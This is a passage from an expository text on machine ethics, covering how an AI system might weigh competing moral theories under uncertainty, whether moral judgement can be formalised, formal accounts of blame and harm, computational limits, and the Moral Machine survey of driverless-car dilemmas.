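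MacAskill and colleagues still think some comparisons between moral theories make sense. Someone who used to count her family's welfare for more than a stranger's, and now suspects that everybody counts equally, has some basis for comparing the two views. But she still has to decide whether the new view gives strangers more weight or her family less.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest way to avoid comparing scales is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. In the example, this means choosing A, and changing theory 2's numbers would not affect that choice.

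However, the answer depends on how people count theories. Suppose the committee learns that theory 1 comes in two versions, which differ only in a rare case unrelated to the robot, and gives each version a credence of 0.3. Theory 2, at 0.4, is now the most likely theory, so the robot should choose C, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of this approach, treat two theories as the same only if the person is certain never to face a situation where they give different instructions. That removes the arbitrariness, but it can count theories that differ only slightly as separate. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different prioritarian theories. On this version, she should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 prioritarian theories condemn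 what it recommends.

Susan could instead choose the option most likely to be right. This fixes the counting problem, but it ignores how wrong an option might be. She would have to choose one of her two reckless options, since the cautious one is certain to be at least slightly wrong.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Another approach, proposed by Ted Lockhart, is to rescale the theories before adding up, so that the best option has the same value on every theory and so does the worst. MacAskill and colleagues object with a case in which Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If each theory's worst acts count the same across all possible decisions, her lie is as bad on the first theory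 as the agony of ten billion people is on the second. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs saving her family, so she has to tell the murderer the truth.

They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. For each theory, subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. In the example this gives:

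| Option | Theory 1, rescaled | Theory 2, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | −1.41 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| C | −1.39 | 0.82 | −0.51 |

B wins again, and dividing theory 2's scores by ten no longer changes the result, because it also divides their standard deviation by ten. The argument for using variance is that a theory which scores all options the same has no influence on the choice. The standard deviation measures how far a theory is from scoring them all the same, so equalising it gives theories with equal credence equal influence.

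Under this method, adding an option that nobody would pick can change which option wins. In the example, an option D that scores −1 on theory 1 and −100 on theory 2 would come last on both. But including it raises theory 2's standard deviation from about 4.5 to about 46, which shrinks the differences between that theory's other scores, and A now beats B. Splitting one option into two, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right, can also change the result. MacAskill and colleagues answer the splitting problem by giving each option a size, so that two halves together count as much as the whole, but somebody has to decide the sizes.

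The problem is worse when there are only two options of equal size. Any theory that prefers one of them then has rescaled scores of +1 and −1, so the more probable theory determines the choice however much is at stake. If a surgeon can only kill the patient for his organs or send him home, 51% credence in the simple utilitarian formula is enough to make killing him the recommended option.

Calculating the variance over every conceivable option would avoid these results, but nobody could do it, so MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options. They also reply that there is no fact about which of two truly incomparable theories has more at stake, which is consistent but won't reassure the patient.

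### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that people imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability they give it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord develop this proposal and favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes.

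The outcome depends on the voting rule. Under majority voting, theory 1's 60 delegates out of 100 can pass A on their own. Under proportional chances voting, if both sides vote for their favourites, A has a 60% chance and C has a 40% chance. Theory 1's delegates can then expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on their own scale, and theory 2's can expect 0.4 × 10 = 4 on theirs. B would give them 8 and 9, so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for it. Dividing theory 2's scores by ten doesn't change this, since its delegates then compare 0.9 with 0.4. The delegates can therefore agree on B without comparing the two scales.

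When no compromise is possible, the decision is a lottery. If the surgeon has two options and 10% credence in the simple utilitarian formula, the patient has a one in ten chance of being killed. Few people would want a hospital to decide this way, and a machine that makes thousands of such decisions would kill hundreds of patients.

The rules of bargaining also need to be settled. Delegates might threaten to support something dreadful unless they get their way, and they might strike different deals if they discussed a year's decisions together instead of one at a time. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a related approach, in which agents representing the theories each receive a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence and then bargain. This works naturally for a charitable budget, since £1,000 can be split into £600 and £400, but it's harder to see how it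 would work for something that can't be divided, such as a kidney.

### Extreme stakes

Even if everyone agreed on a common scale, a very unlikely theory could decide the outcome. With the original scores, the committee might give 1% credence to a third theory, on which B scores −1,000 and the other options score 0. That would take 10 points off B, more than its whole total, and A would win. The robot would then choose A because of a theory the committee may regard as almost certainly false.

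MacAskill and colleagues call this problem fanaticism, and it is worst when the numbers are infinite. Doug, for example, can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of +9.99. He also has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences, naturally represented as a value of −∞. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then −∞, as it would be at any credence above zero. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory that absolutely forbids letting those people die. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of −∞, so the formula can't rank them.

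Doug can't avoid this problem by giving such theories zero credence. On the usual understanding, that would mean no evidence could ever change his mind, which is far too confident about theories that some serious philosophers have held.

*Moral Uncertainty* mainly responds that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem. A tiny chance that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven would also outweigh every other consideration, and decision theorists have no fully satisfactory answer to that either. The difficulty therefore extends beyond ethics, but an engineer still has to deal with it. Equalising variance prevents any finite score from dominating, but it has the drawback already described. An engineer could also cap the scores or ignore theories below some credence, but either choice would itself be a moral decision.

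### Theories that offer no numbers

Many moral theories only rank options, or only divide them into permitted and forbidden. For rankings, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and weights the points by credence. They illustrate it with Jason, who has to hire one of three candidates and is torn between three views:

- Virtue theory (30%) favours candidate A, then B, then C.
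- A non-consequentialist view (30%) favours B, then C, then A.
- A consequentialist view (40%) favours C, then A, then B.

C gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1 points, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.9, so Jason should hire C. If A then withdraws, the views that rank B above C have a combined credence of 60%, so he should hire B, even though no view's ranking of B and C has changed.

The rule also discards information when a theory does assign numbers to the options. In the first example it gives A 1.2 points, B 1.0 and C 0.8, because it ignores how close B comes to being the best option on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use it only for theories that do no more than rank the options. They suggest that an absolute ban on lying might be such a theory. If so, the ban would no longer outweigh everything else in Doug's decision.

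Some theories don't rank every pair of options. On an extreme view, there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's, so an act that helps one person and harms another is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. One way to include such a theory is to fill in its missing comparisons in every consistent way and call one option better only if it ranks higher each time. But there are so many ways to fill them in that even a tiny credence in the theory would leave almost every pair of options unranked.

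### Machines that hedge

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, implemented and tested some of these methods. They trained agents on trolley problems in a small grid world, where each outcome received one score under a utilitarian theory and another under a deontological theory. The utilitarian score counted everyone harmed, while the deontological score counted only the people the agent itself harmed.

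They tried two methods. In the first, which they call Nash voting, a separate program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to spend its votes to get the best results on its own theory. The second method was variance voting, adapted for agents that make a series of decisions. It averages the variance over the situations the agent meets, so it can still respond to the stakes when there are only two options.

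In the ordinary trolley problem, Nash voting chose the action favored by the theory with the higher credence, regardless of how many people were on the main track. Each program used all its votes because it had no later decision to save them for. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how serious the second would be, the programs learned to hold some votes back, and the stakes began to affect the choice. Variance voting took account of the stakes in both versions.

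Another test offered a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |

When X is large, switching is nearly the best action under both theories. Variance voting chose switching when the credences in the two theories were fairly close. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the program for the more probable theory could always secure that theory's top-ranked action.

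Variance voting failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but in many cases adding it made the agent do nothing instead of flicking the switch. This is the same problem as with option D. Nash voting was unaffected, but training with it was often unstable.

Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either method for every purpose, and they expect any method to lack some desirable property, partly because of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Their experiments show that a machine can follow such a method and that the choice of method changes who gets hit. But the researchers wrote the scores by hand, for a world with only a few squares. A real robot would also have to recognise when someone is being harmed or deceived, which Ecoffet and Lehman leave to future work.

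More recent proposals have concentrated on specifying the calculation. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, combine doubts about facts and doubts about theories in one formula:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

The sum covers every pair of a possible context c and a moral theory's scoring function v. Baum and Slavkovik don't build a system, but they give the example of a program that has to decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and the horrors of the Vietnam War. Removing the post has one consideration in its favour, protecting children, while leaving it up has two, the picture's historical importance and its being in the public domain. A program that requires two favourable considerations would permit only leaving it up, but one that lets any unfavourable consideration veto an option might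 permit neither. So the designers have to decide how scores turn into permissions as well as how much credence each theory deserves, and Baum and Slavkovik regard those choices as moral ones.

Upreti and colleagues weight moral aims by probabilities. For each scenario, they rescale the table of weights to run from 0 to 1. This makes scenarios easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a point for avoiding casualties is worth the same as a point for avoiding interference.

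### Where the credences come from

MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be reasonably unsure about ethics, but they don't say how much credence any particular theory deserves. They also leave open whether the rule should use the credences a person actually has or the ones she ought to have. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a machine's credences could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. They trained their agents on a wide range of credences so that an operator could change the setting later without retraining. This is convenient, but it would also let an operator adjust the credences until the machine gave the answer he wanted.

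Bayes' theorem gives a rule for revising a credence, but using it requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if each theory were true. Most people are horrified by the transplant case, in which a surgeon kills one patient to save five others with the organs. Their horror counts against simple utilitarianism if horror is a good guide to wrongness. A utilitarian may reply that people would feel the same horror whether or not the theory was true, since they have good reason to fear surgeons who kill. The two sides would then revise their credences by different amounts, even if both applied the theorem correctly.

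In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. That figure measures how popular the theory is among philosophers, which isn't the same as a 31% chance that it is true.

Rough credences are sometimes enough. With the original scores, B wins for any credence in theory 1 between about 11% and 82%, so committee members could disagree widely about theory 1 and still agree on B. After dividing theory 2's scores by ten, A wins whenever the credence in theory 1 is above about 31%. Members who put it at 40% and 80% would then choose A instead of B.

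## Whether moral judgement can be put in formal terms

Weighing moral theories by credence, proving that a robot obeys its code and fitting weights to people's choices all require putting moral judgements into symbols first. Critics who sometimes object that this is impossible may mean that some moral theories don't fit the formats engineers use, that general principles can't capture what a good person knows, that some options can't be scored against each other, or that the calculation would take too long. The first objection is the easiest to answer, but answering it achieves less than one might hope.

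### Turning a theory into a ranking

The most convenient format for a machine is a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, because the machine can then look for the highest-ranked outcome it can achieve. Utilitarianism already has this form. Deontology doesn't seem to, since it can forbid the act with the best outcome. But philosophers have a method for rewriting other theories as rankings, called consequentialising, which James Dreier described in 1993. The method takes whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and counts them among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban is absolute, nothing else can make up for it. A deontologist can then rank "a surgeon has killed a patient" below "five patients have died of organ failure", and a machine using that ranking would not kill one patient to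 provide organs for the other five.

The method needs adjusting for cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, where Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Many people think he should keep his promise, but two broken promises are worse than one, so a ranking that was the same for everybody would require him to break it. Douglas Portmore and others therefore let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome where he keeps his word, even if a bystander wouldn't.

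Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proved that the rewriting has limits. He requires a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, on which the right acts are always those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. A theory fits such a ranking if and only if it meets these conditions:

- Agent neutrality: given the same options, the same ones are right whoever is choosing.
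- No dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Portmore's version breaks agent neutrality. Brown thinks it gives each person a different thing to maximise, so there is no single good that everybody ought to promote. Not everyone accepts that deontology conflicts with a shared ranking here. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology can be agent-neutral, and Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, defends a form of consequentialism that combines agent-neutral value with prohibitions like Abe's. For an engineer, this is mostly an argument about the word "consequentialist", because she can give each robot its own ranking.

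A doctor who promised the last bed to both Ann and Ben may be in a dilemma. If every broken promise is wrong, nothing she can do is right. But a ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top, and that option would count as right. Dreier answers that theories that allow such dilemmas are implausible. Someone who agrees with Williams that duties can really conflict won't find that convincing.

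Brown illustrates the failure of dominance with a relaxed form of utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as every alternative. Suppose the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units. The threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both are permissible. A ranking would have to put 100 above 80 in the first situation and equal to it in the second.

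Few people hold that exact theory, but in 2017 Joe Horton gave a case with the same structure that is harder to dismiss. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one or both of them, and in either case the falling building will crush her arms. Most people think she may walk away, because the sacrifice is so great. They also think that if she makes the sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one child. But if she could have reached only one child, either saving that child or walking away would have been fine. No fixed ranking of "save one" and "walk away" is consistent with all these judgements.

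A ranking is always possible if the description of each option includes the whole situation. "Saving one child when both were within reach" is then a different option from "saving the only child within reach". But this means no option occurs in two situations, so the ranking only lists verdicts that somebody has already reached.

### Which reasons count and how they weigh

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a format that doesn't need this trick. They represent a moral theory by two things: which properties of the options matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Write N(x, K) for the relevant properties that option x has in situation K, and ⊵ for "outweighs or ties with". Then x is permissible if, for every available option y:

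N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K)

A relevant property of an option can depend on what the alternatives are. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. Taking the medium slice is fine if there is a bigger one on the plate, but greedy if there isn't. A ranking of slices can't express that, but a rule with one relevant property, "is the biggest slice on offer", can. For Horton's passer-by, the property would be "leaves a child to die whom she could have saved without any further sacrifice".

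The format also helps locate disagreements. Suppose two codes for the doctor with one bed both treat broken promises as the only thing that matters. One requires her to break as few promises as possible, so it lets her admit either patient. The other permits only acts that break no promise, so it permits no act at all. The two codes weigh the same reason differently. In the transplant case, by contrast, a utilitarian and a defender of the patient's rights disagree about which reasons count.

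Moral theories can recommend the same action in every case but give different reasons for it. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism largely recommend the same actions. Dietrich and List think the reasons still matter, because a moral theory is supposed to identify what makes an act right. A hospital that only wants the robot to behave well may not care about the reasons until a patient's family asks for them.

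If designers may use any logically possible property, every conceivable set of verdicts can be put in Dietrich and List's form. This means that moral judgement can be represented formally, but also that the form can't favour one theory over another. It accepts "total welfare" and "kills a patient" equally well as relevant properties, and would also accept a morally irrelevant one such as "happens on a Tuesday".

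Consequentialising is no better at settling arguments. The most general version starts from the verdicts of the theory being rewritten and ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones. A surgeon who didn't know whether to take the organs couldn't find out from the ranking, because she would need the answer to construct it. Theories can be rewritten in other directions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone can make utilitarianism look Kantian by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness.

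A common format can still be useful. Seth Lazar rewrites a deontological theory as a ranking so that he can use decision theory to work out what it implies when people are unsure of the facts. This is a benefit for robots, which almost always act on uncertain information. But decision theory needs numbers as well as a ranking, so somebody has to decide, for instance, what risk of killing an innocent person is acceptable.

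### Whether principles can capture what a good person knows

A format shows what moral knowledge could look like on paper, but not whether anyone could write it down. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody could. He thought that if a virtuous person tried to reduce her outlook to rules, however subtle, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This would be because the rules had failed to capture what she knew, not because she had changed her mind.

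Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks rules fail because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one setting can count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it no longer is if the borrower finds out that he stole it from a library. A crowd's enjoyment of a spectacle usually counts in its favour, but it makes a public execution worse. A model with a fixed positive weight for pleasure would count that enjoyment in favour of the execution.

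This is a good argument against fixed weights, but not against formal rules in general. Horty's default rules can accommodate it because one rule can switch off another. For example, the rule that you should return a book to its lender no longer applies if he stole it. Dietrich and List also let the relevant properties vary with the situation. Their only restriction, which few particularists would reject, is that two situations must differ in some respect if different things matter in them.

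Dancy's remaining worry is that the exceptions never end. The friend may have stolen the book from a library that had stolen it from his grandmother. He may also have promised to take it back tomorrow. People seem to handle such complications as they come up, without a stored rule for each.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning:

1. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
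2. They go on to apply the words to new cases, and others can follow what they mean.
3. They could do this only if the acts they call right have some pattern in common.
4. If there is a pattern, somebody could in principle state it, and the statement would be a general principle.

This argument is a challenge for anyone who thinks moral judgement is just one case after another. McDowell can answer that the pattern may be visible only to someone who already has moral concepts. A slap, a joke and a long silence can all be cruel, but described as movements and sounds, they may have nothing in common that sets them apart from kind acts. "Don't be cruel" then states a real pattern, but applying it still takes moral judgement, so an engineer who writes it down hasn't told the robot what to look for. The words "in principle" in the last step also allow for a principle far too long for anyone to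 read.

Both sides can find encouragement in neural networks. Dancy suggested that networks might show how someone could learn morality without principles. Marcello Guarini followed this up in 2006 by training small networks on cases of killing and letting die. He concluded that they could classify some new cases without using any stated principle, but that principles best explained how people reclassify cases. A person who notices that she has treated two similar cases differently looks for a relevant difference, and if she can't find one, she changes one of her verdicts.

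On the other side, a trained network is a finite formula, so if it judged new cases well, there would have to be a pattern of the kind that Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. Good performance on the training cases wouldn't be enough to show this, because a network can also learn labels that have no pattern. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2017 with an image-recognition network and randomly assigned labels. Delphi's good scores came mostly from easy cases, and its mistake about killing one person to save 101 is consistent with both views. Particularists expect mechanical procedures to fail somewhere, while believers in principles can reply that a very simple principle would have prevented the mistake.

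Training networks on text doesn't test McDowell's suggestion either. The text already contains words such as "cruel", "betrayed" and "innocent", so people have done much of the moral sorting before the network receives a case. To show that the pattern exists in the non-moral facts, a network would have to judge well from neutral descriptions or video.

The results so far suggest that much everyday moral judgement follows a pattern a machine can learn, but not that the pattern can be written as the kind of readable code a proof would need.

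### When neither option is better

Even a perfect set of principles might leave some options that no score could represent. Suppose a committee has one kidney and two patients who match it. Cara has small children, and Dev has waited four years longer. After careful thought, the committee finds that neither choice is better. It may seem to follow that the choices are equally good, but the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used, suggests otherwise. Imagine that a new test shows that the kidney would last Dev a month longer than the doctors had expected:

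1. Giving the kidney to Cara is neither better nor worse than giving it to Dev.
2. Giving it to Dev with the extra month is better than giving it to him without.
3. So if Cara and Dev were exactly equal before the test, Dev must be the better choice now.
4. But the extra month doesn't make Dev the better choice.
5. So they weren't equal before the test.

If this is right, no scoring formula can describe the decision, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal. If Cara and Dev both score 50, the extra month raises Dev to perhaps 50.1, and the machine will pick him every time, treating the month as decisive.

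The doubtful step is the claim that the extra month doesn't decide between Cara and Dev. Perhaps one choice was slightly better all along and the committee couldn't tell. John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague. There may be no sharp answer to which of them is the better choice, just as there may be none to which of two men is balder.

Chang thinks such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument that they are comparable uses the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented painter who is barely competent. She then imagines a series of painters from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. One small improvement surely can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Michelangelo must be comparable too, even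 though he is neither better nor worse than Mozart nor exactly as good. Critics answer that this reasoning resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where a series of harmless-looking steps also leads to a false conclusion.

A designer doesn't have to decide between parity and vagueness to build a sensible system. The system should first look for missing information, since a committee that can't choose may only need another test. If the choice is still unresolved, the system should drop every option that is worse than some other and treat the rest as permissible. Brown supports this rule with the example of a tourist who is promised one of the most impressive sights in Britain and taken to Salisbury Cathedral. The tourist can complain if Stonehenge is more impressive, but not merely because the cathedral isn't at least as impressive as Stonehenge.

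The system still has to pick one of the remaining options. Chang has argued that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to people, who can commit themselves to one option. This suits a transplant committee that has time to deliberate, but a car in an emergency will have to follow a default that its makers chose earlier. When the choice is between people with equally serious claims, a lottery has the advantage of giving each of them a chance.

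The system also needs to remember which options it has given up. Suppose a matching program reconsiders its plan every day. On Monday it assigns Dev the kidney that would last the extra month. On Tuesday it switches to Cara, which is permissible because neither choice is better. On Wednesday it switches back to Dev, but by then the better kidney has gone to another hospital, so he gets the original one. Each switch looked acceptable, but the result is worse than Monday's plan. A simple safeguard is to forbid any switch to an option worse than one the program has already given up.

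The kidney survey that let people flip a coin comes close to testing whether this matters in practice. Researchers could slightly improve one patient's prospects and see whether the people who had chosen to flip a coin still would. If so, their original choice didn't mean they judged the patients equal.

### Calculating blame

Formal work has gone better when researchers have tackled one moral concept at a time. In 2018, Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of blameworthiness that uses causal models, which are sets of variables with equations describing how each depends on the others. To find what would have happened if someone had acted differently, a program changes the variable for the act and recalculates the rest.

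The definition compares what a person did, a, with each alternative, a′. Let δ be the amount by which a′ would have lowered the probability of the bad outcome, according to the person's own beliefs. Let c be the extra cost of a′, and let N be a number that fixes how much cost matters. If a′ wouldn't have lowered the probability, δ is 0, and if it wouldn't have cost more, c is 0. The degree of blame is the highest value, over all the alternatives, of:

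δ × (N − c) / N

Suppose a doctor sends a patient home, believing he has a 30% chance of dying there and would have a 5% chance in hospital. The difference, δ, is 0.25. If admitting him had a cost of 0, her degree of blame for his death is 0.25. If admitting him meant moving another patient, at a cost of 40 when N is 100, her degree of blame is 0.25 × (100 − 40)/100 = 0.15. The formula captures several things people care about, including that a doctor can be blameworthy for an act she thought would probably turn out well, and that the cost of the alternative can partly excuse her.

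A well-known type of case causes trouble for it. Two nurses want a patient dead, and each cuts the power to his ventilator at the same moment, certain that the other will do it too. If either had stayed at home, the patient would still have died, so δ is 0 for both and neither is to blame, which can't be right. Meir Friedenberg and Halpern responded in 2019 by calculating the group's blame first and then dividing it with the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result. If the nurses could have saved him by both holding back, without sacrificing anything, each gets half the blame. This is much better than none, but many people would say that acting alongside someone else doesn't halve a murderer's guilt.

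Negligence is another difficulty. A doctor who never looked at the test results may sincerely believe that her patient is in no danger, in which case δ calculated from her beliefs is 0. The obvious fix is to calculate δ from the beliefs she ought to have had, as a court would, but someone then has to decide how much a doctor ought to know.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Halpern defined harm in a similar way in 2022. In their account, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than an alternative and below a default level of welfare. The default explains why failing to give someone a present doesn't harm her. A patient refused a kidney is harmed if the default is getting one, but not if the default is staying on dialysis. So the formula can help check whether a hospital applies its view of harm consistently, but the hospital has to choose the default.

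Causal diagrams can also model how people actually judge. In *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Varshney (2026) formalises the psychologist Kurt Gray's theory that people see every wrong as an agent harming a vulnerable victim. Perceived wrongness rises with the product of how intentional the act seems, how vulnerable the victim seems and how clearly the act caused the harm. The model includes some habits of judgement that few would recommend. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a company boss who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment but not caring. People call the effect intentional if it is harmful and unintentional if it is beneficial, though his attitude is the same. In the equations, suffering therefore increases the intention that people attribute to the agent.

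The model also divides a group's intention by the number of its members, so each person in a large crowd seems hardly responsible. Varshney links this to the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave it to someone else to help. For the two nurses, the model gives a half each, the same figure that Friedenberg and Halpern reached as a fair division. Their figure is a claim about what people deserve, while the model's is about how people think, and the algebra doesn't show this difference. Varshney doesn't defend Gray's theory against its rivals, and a machine that ran the equations would at best predict what people will condemn.

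### How hard the calculation is

A formal theory may also be correct but useless because nobody can work out what it requires. In a 2024 study of the computational complexity of ethics, Jakob Stenseke, then at Lund University, found that most of the problems he drew from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable. This means that solving them exactly can take impractically long as they get bigger.

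A consequentialist agent can have too many options to compare. With 10 possible acts at each of 20 steps, it has 10²⁰ sequences to compare, before it considers how other people might respond. Rules can reduce the computation, because an agent that only has to avoid forbidden acts doesn't need to find the best one. But checking whether a large set of rules is consistent can also take far too long. Virtue ethics shifts the computation to learning, which has its own limits.

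These results are mostly about worst cases. Finding the largest number of transplants in a kidney exchange is NP-hard when hospitals limit cycles to three pairs, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible exchange. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved this in 2007, also built a program that could handle an exchange of national size. The difficulty is no reason to prefer human judges, who face the same problems and calculate more slowly. It does mean that no designer can keep a promise to find the best act in every situation.

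Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, turn these limits into an account of why there are several moral theories. They describe moral thinking by its breadth, b, which is how many people, groups and relationships it keeps apart, and its depth, H, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. With a fixed budget B, a thinker has to satisfy:

αb + βbH^p ≤ B

Here α and β are costs, and p, which is at least 1, determines how fast the cost grows with depth. If p is 1 and depth accounts for nearly all the cost, someone who considers twice as many people can look only about half as far ahead.

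Their worked example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can penalise just the extremists or the connector as well. A penalty reduces polarisation at once but causes resentment, which spreads over time. The scores below are total welfare, so higher is better:

| Steps considered | Penalise extremists only | Penalise the connector too |
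|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead penalises the connector and gets the worse long-run result, because resentment spreads further from someone with so many links. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead she looks, since she can't penalise them separately. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the point and didn't measure them on a real network.

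Kanwal and colleagues treat moral theories as strategies for saving effort. Utilitarians consider many people and use simple addition. Contractualists consider few people but examine each person's objections in depth. Deontologists use rules to reduce the options, and virtuous people rely on trained habits when there is no time to think. Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures. They also warn that a machine that copies people's judgements may learn shortcuts that people need and it doesn't, which is a fair objection to learning ethics from quick survey answers.

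As an explanation of moral disagreement, though, the proposal assumes too much. It measures every strategy by how far the strategy falls short of a fixed "ground-truth" welfare function, which adds up welfare over people, relationships and time. A deontologist wouldn't accept that standard. A surgeon who refuses to kill one patient to save five others can do the sum in her head, and she would still refuse if she could predict every consequence, so limited computing power doesn't explain her refusal. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people can also disagree about the welfare function itself, and say that they aren't arguing for any particular values. Philosophers who spend their careers on these questions still divide fairly evenly among the main theories, which suggests that lack of time to think isn't the main cause of disagreement.

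### What would settle it

Mathematicians have largely answered the question about representation, and more theorems are unlikely to decide whether principles can capture moral knowledge. A contest between believers in principles and particularists might help. The believers would write a code short enough for a doctor to read, covering one area such as kidney allocation, and then freeze it. The particularists would write new cases designed to break the code, described only in non-moral terms. A panel would judge those cases with full information, plenty of time and a chance to discuss them.

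If the panel agreed and the code matched its verdicts through several rounds, the believers in principles would be right about kidneys. If the panel agreed but the code kept failing, even after its writers repaired it between rounds, the result would fit McDowell's prediction. Organisers could also enter a network trained on the panel's earlier verdicts. If it succeeded where the code failed, the verdicts would follow a pattern that nobody had managed to write down, and a hospital could predict good judgements without being able to prove that its robot would make them.

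Whether moral judgement can be put in formal terms may well differ between areas. A rule about consent to surgery has a much better chance of being stated formally than a rule about what to tell a friend whose marriage is failing. The same panel could also judge slightly improved versions of the options it found hardest, to test whether its members treat the original options as equal.

All of this depends on the panel agreeing. If its members still disagreed after sharing the facts and hearing one another's reasons, no single code could match all their judgements, and that wouldn't count against principles. The hospital would then have to find a fair way to combine the judgements, or decide whose to follow.

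## Whether a formal rule can settle moral disagreement

The largest collection of moral judgements meant for machines is about car crashes. A team led from MIT gathered it through an online game called the Moral Machine, launched in June 2016. Each session presented 13 choices about a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

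The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. Some were in the car and others on the road, and some pedestrians were crossing illegally. Players' strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scenes. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

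The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster has North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one has Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Eastern players had a much weaker preference for the young than Southern players did. Southern players had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for people over pets. In countries with more economic inequality, players favoured high-status characters more. Most of these were differences of degree, but they could still matter to a carmaker. A car that used the world's average preferences and one that used Japan's could choose differently between one child and two old people.

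Awad and colleagues didn't want governments to treat the Moral Machine results as the final word. The players were self-selected, and every death in the game was certain, while deaths on real roads rarely are. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age, and Germany wrote a similar ban into law in 2021. Awad and colleagues accept that a government may overrule the public on this, but they expect a strong backlash if a car sacrifices children.

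### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the game's data into a procedure that a car could follow. They accept that nobody can supply the true moral principles, and propose to use society's opinion instead. Their system has four steps:

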